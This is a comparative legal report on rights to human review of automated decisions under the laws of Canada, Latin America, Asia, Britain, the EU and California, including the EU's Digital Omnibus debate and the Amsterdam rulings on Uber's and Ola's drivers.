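In 2025 a Republican budget bill would have discouraged or barred states from regulating AI, including through laws like these, for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the ground that it might force AI models to produce false results.

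Only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can override a state law, and Congress does not appear to have done so by December 2026. Federal pressure can still influence what states enact, and Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its Act. In Colorado, as in the federal memos, the provisions on discrimination were cut back far more than those on human review. A review requirement is easier to defend politically because it makes a company reconsider a case but does not define a fair result.

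Colorado's new law will take effect on 1 January unless a pending court challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A delay would make applicants wait longer for a right that Colorado first enacted in 2024.

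## How do laws in Canada, Latin America and Asia word it?

The rules in these countries range from guaranteed human intervention in Chile to no provision in India. China and South Korea let people refuse some automated decisions. Quebec lets people put their case to an employee who can change the decision, while Brazil offers a review that another program may carry out. Canada's federal government requires a human to make its most serious decisions, but that rule does not bind private companies.

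| Text | Status in December 2026 | Operative words | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding on federal departments since 2019 | "The final decision must be made by a human" | Prohibition, for high-impact decisions only |
| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | In force since September 2023 | "opportunity to submit observations" | Human review on request, loosely worded |
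| Brazil, data protection law, Article 20 | In force since 2020 | "right to request the review" | Review on request, not necessarily by a human |
| Chile, data protection law, Article 8 bis | In force since 1 December 2026 | "right to object to and not to be subject to" | Opt-out or prohibition, plus human review on request |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | In force since November 2021 | "right to refuse" | Opt-out |
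| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | In force since March 2024 | "right to refuse" | Opt-out with wide exceptions, or an explanation |
| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Enacted in 2023; main duties due to start in May 2027 | None | None |

The quotations from Brazil, Chile, China and South Korea are translations.

### Canada's rule for federal departments

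The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets administrative rules for the federal government. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

A department's obligations depend on its system's impact level, which the department works out with a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and the score as a percentage of that maximum determines the level.

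| Impact level | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | A program or a human |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | A program or a human |
| III, high | 51–75% | Only a human |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Only a human |

At the two higher levels, the process must also include specific points at which people intervene. These requirements come from the 2023 version of the directive, which the government amended on 24 June 2025. The consultation draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the human final decision and added that people must review the system's recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness". The summary of the final amendments in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* does not mention weakening the requirement for a human final decision,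 so it presumably still stands.

Suppose a woman in Manila applies to visit her daughter in Toronto, and software recommends refusing her because it predicts she will overstay. If the system is at level III, an officer must make the decision, even if she doesn't ask for that. At level II, the software may refuse her by itself, but the department must tell her how to challenge the refusal.

Moving a system from level III to level II is easier than it looks. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which puts it at level III. But if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for reducing risk, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 per cent, to 45 per cent. That puts the system at level II, where no human has to decide. The department could earn many of those points through consultation, data checks and privacy measures, without anyone reading the woman's application.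 Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know how to answer a question should choose the lowest-scoring answer, which can lower the level if the question is about risk.

The directive also covers software that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal. It does not cover systems that apply simple legal criteria, such as a minimum age, or most systems from before April 2020. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems. Other departments can ask an internal board for exceptions.

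The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores the directive, but the directive gives the woman in Manila no legal claim. She could ask a court to review the refusal under ordinary administrative law, and her lawyer might cite the directive as evidence of what counts as a fair procedure.

### The failed federal bill

Canada's federal privacy law for companies dates from 2000 and has no rule on automated decisions. Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022, would have replaced that law and added an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The privacy part would have let people ask a company to explain an automated decision, prediction or recommendation that could significantly affect them. The AI part would have required developers and operators of "high-impact" systems to manage their risks. Neither part included a right to have a human make or review a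 decision.

The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The government that took office later that year said it would not revive the AI part as it stood, and Parliament does not appear to have passed a replacement by December 2026.

### Quebec's section 12.1

Quebec has gone further than the federal Parliament. The *Act to modernize legislative provisions as regards the protection of personal information* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2021), which reformed Quebec's privacy law, received assent on 22 September 2021. Its rule on automated decisions took effect two years later, according to the law firm Lavery.

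The rule is section 12.1 of LégisQuébec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), the official consolidated text. It applies when a business makes a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of personal information. The business then has three duties:

- It must tell the person that the decision was automated, at the latest when it announces the decision.
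- If she asks, it must tell her what information it used, the reasons for the decision and the "principal factors and parameters" behind it, and that she can have the information corrected.
- It must let her submit observations to an employee "in a position to review the decision".

Section 12.1 has no exception for contracts or consent. It doesn't require the decision to be significant either, so as worded it covers a shop whose program denies somebody a discount voucher. It doesn't forbid any automated decision, which is probably why legislators could make it so broad.

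The section is weak on what happens after the person writes in. It requires the business to have an employee who *can* review the decision, but does not expressly require the employee to review it, reply to her or meet a deadline. A business that threw her letter away would have trouble arguing that it had given her a real opportunity, but one that read it and replied with one line confirming the refusal would have a better case.

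Section 11 requires a business to make sure that the information it uses to make a decision about somebody is accurate and up to date, and to keep that information for at least a year afterwards. If a lender relied on a false record, the record should still exist if the person complains within that year.

An amendment from the Quebec National Assembly gave people the same chance to submit observations to public bodies. Mondaq's *Proposed Amendments to Québec Privacy Law* reports that the bill proposed penalties for businesses of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for breaches such as breaking the rule on automated decisions.

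### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 originally let people request that solely automated decisions be reviewed "by a natural person". That phrase was disputed for more than a year.

| Date | What happened | Did the review have to be human? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The law was enacted | Yes |
| December 2018 | A provisional measure, a temporary decree by the president, rewrote Article 20 | No |
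| Mid-2019 | Congress made the measure permanent but added a paragraph on human review | Yes, if the president signed it |
| 8 July 2019 | President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph | No |
| 2 October 2019 | Congress upheld the veto | No |

The Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) gives the reasons for the veto, which the economy and science ministries, the federal comptroller and the central bank had all requested. The president argued that a right to human review of every solely automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. He said it would also interfere with credit risk analysis and so reduce the supply of credit to consumers, affecting prices, inflation and even monetary policy.

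This seems overstated, because a lender would have needed a human only for customers who asked for a review, and the message gave no estimate of how many would. The vetoed paragraph also required the data protection authority to consider a company's size and the volume of data it processed when writing the detailed rules. The authority could presumably have given a five-person startup more time, or a simpler procedure, than a national bank. But the paragraph said that a natural person "must" carry out the review, so the authority probably could not have exempted startups altogether, and the president's concern about them had some basis.

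The current text, in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), gives people a right to request a review of decisions "taken solely on the basis of automated processing" that affect their interests, expressly including decisions that define their credit profile. Serpro, a state-owned technology company, concluded in its notice *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that another machine could now do the review.

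That is probably right. A borrower could argue that "review" implies a human, but Congress considered that requirement and did not keep it. A stronger argument would be that rerunning the same program on the same data is not a review.

In other respects Article 20 is wider than the GDPR's rule. It has no exceptions for contracts or consent, and it covers decisions that affect a person's interests, even if not significantly. People can also ask for clear information about the criteria behind a decision. If a company withholds it as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The article does not expressly allow an audit when a company explains a decision badly.

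Bill 2338/2023, on artificial intelligence, would restore human review for some decisions. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 includes a right to such review for decisions by high-risk systems, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Those qualifications would let companies argue that review is impractical, much as the president did in 2019. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies and does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

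### Chile's new law

Chile's Law 21.719 of December 2024 took effect on 1 December 2026. It rewrote the country's 1999 data protection law and added Article 8 bis, which gives people a right "to object to and not to be subject to" decisions based on automated processing that have legal effects or significantly affect them. Djeffal lists an earlier rule of this kind in Uruguay, from 2008.

The Chilean wording combines an opt-out with a prohibition, two forms that European lawyers spent years trying to tell apart. The new data protection agency and the courts will have to decide whether a lender may let its program make decisions until somebody objects.

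The exceptions are the European ones: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given prior express consent, or a law with safeguards authorises it. But a company that relies on any of them must still provide for an explanation, human intervention, a chance for the person to state her view, and a review. The GDPR's text requires less for decisions authorised by law.

Article 8 bis also lacks the word "solely". If a bank manager looked at a customer's score and refused her, the customer could argue that the decision was "based on" automated processing. The bank would reply that the manager made the decision, whereas the article's heading refers to automated individual decisions.

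### Rights to refuse in China and South Korea

China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since 1 November 2021. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on her rights and interests. She can also refuse to let an organisation make such a decision "solely through automated decision-making methods". Article 24 has no exceptions for contracts or consent, unlike the European and Chilean rules.

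If the organisation still wants to make a decision after she refuses, it has to involve a person, but Article 24 does not expressly require it to decide her case again and sets no deadline for doing so. Under Article 50, she can sue an organisation that rejects her request.

South Korea's rule is much narrower but more detailed about what the organisation must do next. Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024, covers only decisions by "completely automated" systems, including AI. A person may refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. Unless the organisation has a good reason not to, it must then stop applying the decision or take other steps, such as having a human process the case again.

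However, the right to refuse does not apply if the organisation processed the data with the person's consent, under a law, or because it was necessary for a contract or for steps the person requested before entering into one. Most automated decisions by companies probably fall under one of these exceptions, in which case the person can only ask for an explanation. The article also excludes automated decisions by government agencies under the country's general law on public administration, whereas Canada's directive covers only government.

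South Korea's separate AI Basic Act requires human supervision of some systems but does not restore the right to refuse.

### India's omission

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023 gives people no right to refuse an automated decision, have a human review it or learn the reasons for it. In 2018 an expert committee under a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, had considered a right to object to automated decisions but left it out of its draft bill, preferring to make organisations responsible for preventing discrimination.

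The nearest provision is section 8(3), which requires an organisation to ensure the "completeness, accuracy and consistency" of personal data it is likely to use to make a decision that affects somebody. This applies whether a person or a program decides. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the duty starts in May 2027.

### What this means for a refused borrower

Suppose a baker applies online for a loan to replace her oven. The lender's program refuses her within seconds, because it has confused her with a woman of the same name who defaulted on a car loan.

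| Where she lives | What she can demand from the lender | Must a human consider her case? |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Her data, and a correction | No |
| Quebec | Notice, reasons, a correction, and a chance to submit observations | Probably, once she writes in |
| Brazil | The criteria, a correction and a review | No |
| Chile | An explanation, human intervention and a review | Yes, on request |
| China | An explanation, and no solely automated decision | Yes, if she refuses the automated decision and the lender decides again |
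| South Korea | An explanation | Not if the contract exception applies |
| India | A correction, from May 2027 | No |

Quebec's act clearly covers credit unions, but banks come under federal law, and lawyers disagree about whether the act also binds them. In South Korea, a separate law on credit information lets a loan applicant submit facts in her favour and ask for her credit score to be recalculated, though a program may do this.

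She may not need a human to fix this particular mistake. Once she finds out about the car loan and has the record corrected, the same program might approve her. Brazil's review or a correction in Ontario could therefore work well for her, provided she knows what to correct. Lenders in Quebec must tell her that a program made the decision and, if she asks, why. In Ontario she would have to request her file and spot the other woman's debt herself.

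If every fact in her file were correct, running the program again might not help her. Perhaps her income fell by half last year because she closed the bakery for four months to care for her father, and it has since recovered. A program that uses only annual income would refuse her again. In Chile she could insist that somebody hear her explanation, and in Quebec she could send it to an employee with the power to act on it. The Brazilian lender could rerun its program and tell her that the result was the same.

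## Why have Britain and the European Commission tried to loosen the rule?

British ministers and the European Commission have both argued that the old rule on automated decisions is unclear and holds back useful automation. Britain has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, companies and public bodies there may normally let a program make a significant decision about somebody, as long as the person can have a human review it afterwards. The Commission's smaller change to Article 22 of the GDPR, proposed in November 2025, is not yet law. EU governments have resisted the proposed new structure for the article but accepted part of the Commission's argument about contracts.

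### Britain's four new articles

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so its old rule matched the EU's, including its three exceptions. In 2021 a government taskforce led by the Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith recommended deleting Article 22. Most people who answered a public consultation opposed that, and in 2022 ministers decided to keep the safeguards but drop the general ban. Two Conservative bills failed to become law. The Labour government elected in 2024 then put much the same scheme into its Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

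The Act replaced Article 22 of the British GDPR with four articles:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect.
- Article 22B restricts significant decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. A program may make them alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and there is also a substantial public interest.
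- Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

The Act created a new legal ground for processing data for certain purposes, such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies, without weighing those purposes against the person's interests. Article 22B also bars a controller that relies on this ground from leaving a significant decision to a program.

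The police have a parallel set of rules, which let them withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect who never learns of an automated decision should therefore get a human review without asking, whereas someone refused a loan has to request one.

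### One refused loan before and after

Suppose a childminder in Leeds applies online for a £3,000 loan to replace her boiler. The lender's program scans her bank statements, wrongly classifies the rent she transfers to her sister each month as repayments on a hidden debt, and rejects her application.

| Question | Refused in January 2026 | Refused in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May the program refuse her on its own? | Only under an exception, most likely the one for contracts | Yes |
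| What if no exception applies? | The refusal is unlawful | The lender does not need one |
| Can she explain the transfers to a human? | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
| Does the reviewer have to approve the loan? | No | No |
| What if payments to a clinic also counted against her? | The stricter rule on health data applies | Much the same rule applies |

Very little changes for her. She can ask for an employee under either version, and the employee might understand the transfers at a glance. She loses only the argument that an employee should have decided in the first place. That argument would have been weak against a lender that received thousands of applications a day, but it might have succeeded against one that received thirty a week.

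The reform matters more for organisations that had no good exception to rely on. Examples are an employer choosing between six candidates, a letting agent that screens tenants for landlords, and a council that has the power to allocate housing but no statute authorising it to automate the choice. They no longer have to show that automation is necessary, but they still need an ordinary legal ground for using the data and must offer the safeguards.

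The Uber case shows how far the two systems have diverged. In Britain, letting software suspend drivers before a human had looked at their cases would probably no longer be a breach by itself. A regulator would have to show that Uber had failed to inform the drivers properly or to give them a real review.

### The argument in Britain

Ministers said that organisations were unsure when the old exceptions applied and so avoided useful automation. They hoped clearer rules would help the economy and speed up public services, and stressed that people would keep their safeguards.

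The argument about uncertainty has some merit. The new articles still depend on vague terms such as "significant", but misjudging them now has less serious consequences. A company that was unsure whether its decision was significant used to risk making it unlawfully, whereas now it can offer everybody a review without first settling the question. The claim that the old rule held back automation is less convincing for lending, because lenders already automated credit decisions on a large scale under the contract exception.

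Campaign groups, including Open Rights Group and Public Law Project, objected that the Act shifts the burden onto individuals. Organisations previously had to justify automation before using it, but now the person affected has to notice the decision, suspect a mistake and ask for help. Many won't, because they don't know they have the right. A tenant rejected by a screening program may also lose the flat before anyone reads her complaint.

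The stricter rule on sensitive data addresses only part of this objection because, like the EU's rule, it does not cover income, postcode, age or sex.

Critics also disliked the powers in Article 22D. For example, a minister could declare by regulation that refusing a small loan is not a significant decision, and borrowers would then lose the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot amend them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, drew attention to these powers in October 2025, when it reviewed whether British law still protected Europeans' data adequately. The Commission still renewed its approval of British law that December.

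### The Commission's new wording

By then the Commission wanted to change the EU's rule too. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026 and delayed much of the AI Act. The part on data, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal.

The Commission's draft of Article 22 appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working document for the member states' governments.

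| | Article 22 now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A person has the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision | A decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but "only where" an exception applies |
| Contract exception | The decision is "necessary" for a contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a program |
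| Other exceptions | Authorised by law; explicit consent | The same |
| Human intervention on request | Yes, for contract and consent | No change intended |

*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects to the new opening because it turns a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

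This objection seems overstated. A rule that a company may automate a decision "only where" one of three conditions is met still forbids automation in all other cases. The new opening is arguably a clearer prohibition than the current one, which lawyers spent years reading as a right to object. EDRi's concern about how people would come to see the rule is stronger, since a text that begins with what companies may do can make automation look normal. The draft would also remove the word "right", which matters to people who want to invoke the article themselves.

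The draft also seems to have contained a mistake. It merged the article's first two paragraphs into one but kept a third paragraph that guarantees human intervention for the exceptions listed in "paragraph 2". Read literally, that guarantee would have referred to a list that no longer existed. A court would probably have corrected the reference, but the error risked creating uncertainty in an amendment meant to make the law more certain.

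### When is automation necessary?

The change to the contract exception matters more. The EU's data protection authorities took the view in 2018 guidelines that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Under this view, an employer with six candidates cannot leave the choice to a program, because it could read their applications. The Commission's wording would make that alternative irrelevant. According to the accompanying recital, the fact that a human could also decide "does not prevent" a company from using a program.

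Under the recital, companies should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions. The employer would therefore have to compare programs with each other, but would not have to compare them with having a manager read six letters.

Defenders of the change can argue that the Commission was only confirming what Article 22 already says. The article requires the *decision* to be necessary for the contract, but does not expressly require the automation to be necessary. A lender, for example, cannot make a loan without deciding whether to make it. The Commission said it wanted "greater legal certainty", and maintained that the package as a whole would not lower protection.

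There is also a reasonable practical case for loosening the rule. Under the authorities' approach, a large lender may be able to justify a program that a small competitor cannot. Neither knows exactly what is allowed, and regulators in different countries may decide differently.

EDRi replies that the new test would be circular. A bank could close its lending desks, offer loans only through an app, and then argue that it needs a program because nobody is left to make the decisions. Today a regulator can answer that the bank could employ somebody, but that answer would no longer help under the Commission's wording.

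EDRi overstates the current test when it says automation must be indispensable and not merely efficient. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, even though a large enough staff could presumably do it. But the circularity objection is a good one, and the proposal doesn't adequately answer it. If the mere need for a decision were enough to make automation "necessary", almost every contract would qualify, and the rule would be certain only because companies would nearly always win.

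The Commission could have addressed the small lender's problem more directly, for instance by listing kinds of decisions that companies may automate. Turki (2026) points out in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that it also prepared the package without a full impact assessment. She cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

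Workers have another reason to worry about the package because it would restrict requests for personal data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work. Under the Commission's draft, a company could refuse a request if the person was abusing the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber might accuse a driver of this for gathering evidence for an employment claim. Without the data, the driver would find it harder to show that a program had suspended him, or to tell a reviewer what the program got wrong.

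### How the Council changed course twice

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has to agree on the amendments with the European Parliament. The Council's first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, removed the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) confirms that both the new article and the accompanying recital were removed. EDRi welcomed this as a step in the right direction in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement from 17 March, but still wanted legislators to reject the whole package.

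In April the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, circulated a second text. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes this text as keeping the "structure of the prohibition" and the individual's right, as several governments had demanded. But the text also restored part of the change by bringing back recital 38, with the clarification that a company relying on a contract need not show that only a program could make the decision.

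| Date | Text | What happens to Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission's proposal | New opening; wider contract exception |
| 20 February 2026 | First Council compromise | No change |
| 17 April 2026 | Note on the second compromise | Prohibition kept; contract clarification in recital 38 |
| 22 June 2026 | Draft negotiating position | Recital 38 keeps the clarification |
| 21 October 2026 | Agreed negotiating position | Probably the same as in June |

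The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) shows how the two ideas fit together. Its recital first restates the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, then repeats the Commission's sentence that a human's ability to make the decision does not stop a company from automating it.

The data protection authorities may have influenced this compromise. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package in February, and the presidency took it into account when preparing the April text. Keeping the prohibition fits the authorities' long-standing reading of Article 22, but the contract clarification is much harder to reconcile with their 2018 guidelines.

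A clarification in a recital has less force than one in the article itself, but "necessary" is vague enough that a court could follow recital 38 without contradicting the article, and lenders' lawyers would certainly cite it. The compromise would therefore formally keep the prohibition while giving companies much of what the Commission had offered them on contracts.

After the June draft, governments took until 21 October to agree on a position, which the Irish presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position is document ST 14756/26, which White links in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It probably keeps the June approach to Article 22, since the main disputes that autumn were about other subjects, including cookies, pseudonymised data and the use of personal data to train AI (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,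 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Germany's reported objections were about cookies.

The Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the agreement as a way to simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. Some businesses wanted more simplification. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the Council for backing away from simplifying the GDPR and calls this a step in completely the wrong direction.

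### Waiting for Parliament

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the provisions on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, the privacy organisation that Max Schrems chairs.

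The ranking places the centre-right European People's Party worst on privacy. Only the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and the Left receive clearly positive scores. The grades are a campaign group's own and cover every subject in the package, so they are a poor guide to how Parliament will vote on Article 22. They do suggest that the Commission's wording could find supporters in Parliament, even though the Council has dropped some of it.

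Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its negotiators can begin talks with the Council and the Commission only after that, so the institutions will miss the December 2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March. The existing Article 22 continues to bind companies in the EU until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

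## When does a person's involvement count as a human decision?

The EU's rule on automated decisions and Britain's replacement for it both apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. In general, involvement counts if somebody considered the case before the decision took effect and could realistically have changed the result. A signature alone is not enough in the EU, Britain or California, though their tests differ in what the person must know and look at. None sets a minimum time the person must spend on each case.

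### The European guidelines

Article 22 of the GDPR does not define "solely", but the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the word in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the guidelines' main warning, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a program's profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

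Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. When the organisation assesses the risks of its system, it should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave open the difficult case of an employee who studies every file carefully and still agrees with the program 99 times out of 100. She may be deferring to the program, or the program may be good.

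In a 2019 blog post, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed the cases (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). This seems right, because a high rate of agreement is only a reason to ask for evidence of that assessment. The ICO added that organisations must not penalise reviewers for overriding the system.

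### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain's new Article 22A puts the phrase "no meaningful human involvement" into statute. Section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) reproduces, applies the same words to the police.

The statute does not define "meaningful". It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling. A minister can declare in regulations that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. For example, the regulations could say that a manager who has access to both a candidate's score and application is meaningfully involved, however quickly the manager decides. No minister appears to have used this power by December 2026.

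Companies therefore rely mainly on the regulator's guidance. The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment, is whether a person has "real influence" on the outcome before it takes effect. The person must have the competence, authority and discretion to change the result. Their involvement does not count if they apply the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate.

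Work that people do before or after the decision does not count either. A psychologist who helps choose the factors in a hiring score has no influence on a particular applicant's result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* separates human *involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made, from human *intervention*, which is a review afterwards. Letting applicants appeal therefore does not turn an employer's automated rejection into a human one.

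The recruitment report drew on work with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*. Most employers believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates themselves. The ICO disagreed, as it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

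In the report's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager's training tells her to review all of them, and she can read every candidate's answers. In practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

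One hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, and candidates the software scores low are the most likely to get an automated one. An employer can't prove that a rejected candidate got a human decision by showing how carefully it considered the successful ones.

In a survey cited by the ICO, 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely, with no person involved. The survey was run by Zinc, a company that sells background checks.

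The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft dated 31 March, which will inform a statutory code of practice. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have training in the system's logic, limits and risks. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November.

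### What Parliament's human rights committee wants

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, had taken evidence on systems including those that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make that person's involvement meaningful. The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

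The committee's standard is stricter than the ICO's. A manager who reads an application after seeing a score of 54 might have the authority, discretion and competence that the ICO requires, but the score may already have influenced her view. To meet the committee's standard, an employer might have to let her read the application before she sees the score.

Crick, a government department's chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available.

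The committee's recommendations do not bind ministers, who had two months to reply. The committee also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI systems that significantly affect people and to explain what they use them for (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). That would help a rejected applicant, who otherwise may have no reason to ask what the reviewer did.

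### California's checklist

American lawmakers have used many phrases for human review in their bills. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists "oversight", "significant oversight", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review" among them, and notes that it is often unclear whether the human makes the decision or only hears an appeal.

California's privacy rules are more precise. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because a business uses the output "without human involvement". Involvement counts only if the reviewer does or has all of the following:

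- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This definition is part of a binding regulation, unlike the European guidelines and the British draft. This helps companies know what to do, but it also makes it easier for them to write a procedure that matches the list only on paper.

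| Element | EU guidelines, 2018 | Britain: statute and ICO guidance | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision; considers all relevant data | Competence; the draft also expects training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Can interpret the output; reviews it with other relevant information |
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter it before it is applied, with discretion | To make or change it |
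| Independence | Must not routinely apply the output without influencing the result | Must consider whether the output was appropriate; no penalty for overriding | Must do her own analysis; nothing on penalties |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but high volumes are a warning sign | No minimum |
| Records | Degree and stage of involvement, in the risk assessment | Employer should be able to demonstrate involvement | None in the definition |

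Time is the most obvious gap, since a reviewer with training, authority and a full file may still have only seconds to read it. A court could reasonably infer a minimum from words such as "analyse" or "meaningful", but would have to decide case by case how much time is enough. A fixed number of minutes would also work poorly, because a disability claim takes longer to read than an application for a Saturday job.

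### What the Amsterdam court asked about Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted their data and explanations of automated decisions. In one case, Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it accused of fraud.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions to close accounts. Its software flagged suspicious activity, but a specialist risk team investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

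The appeal court looked more closely at the employees' role. They worked in Kraków, far from the drivers, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to be heard. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than a symbolic act, so it treated the deactivations as solely automated.

The judges held that Uber, which knew how its team worked, had to show what the team contributed. They did not hold that two employees in another country can never make a real decision, or that a company must always interview a driver first. Uber might have won if the employees had recorded in their notes which trips they examined and why they rejected an innocent explanation.

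The Ola case involved decisions with less human input. The lower court had found that no person was involved when Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for invalid trips. The appeal court ordered the company to explain how it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles in decisions about drivers' work.

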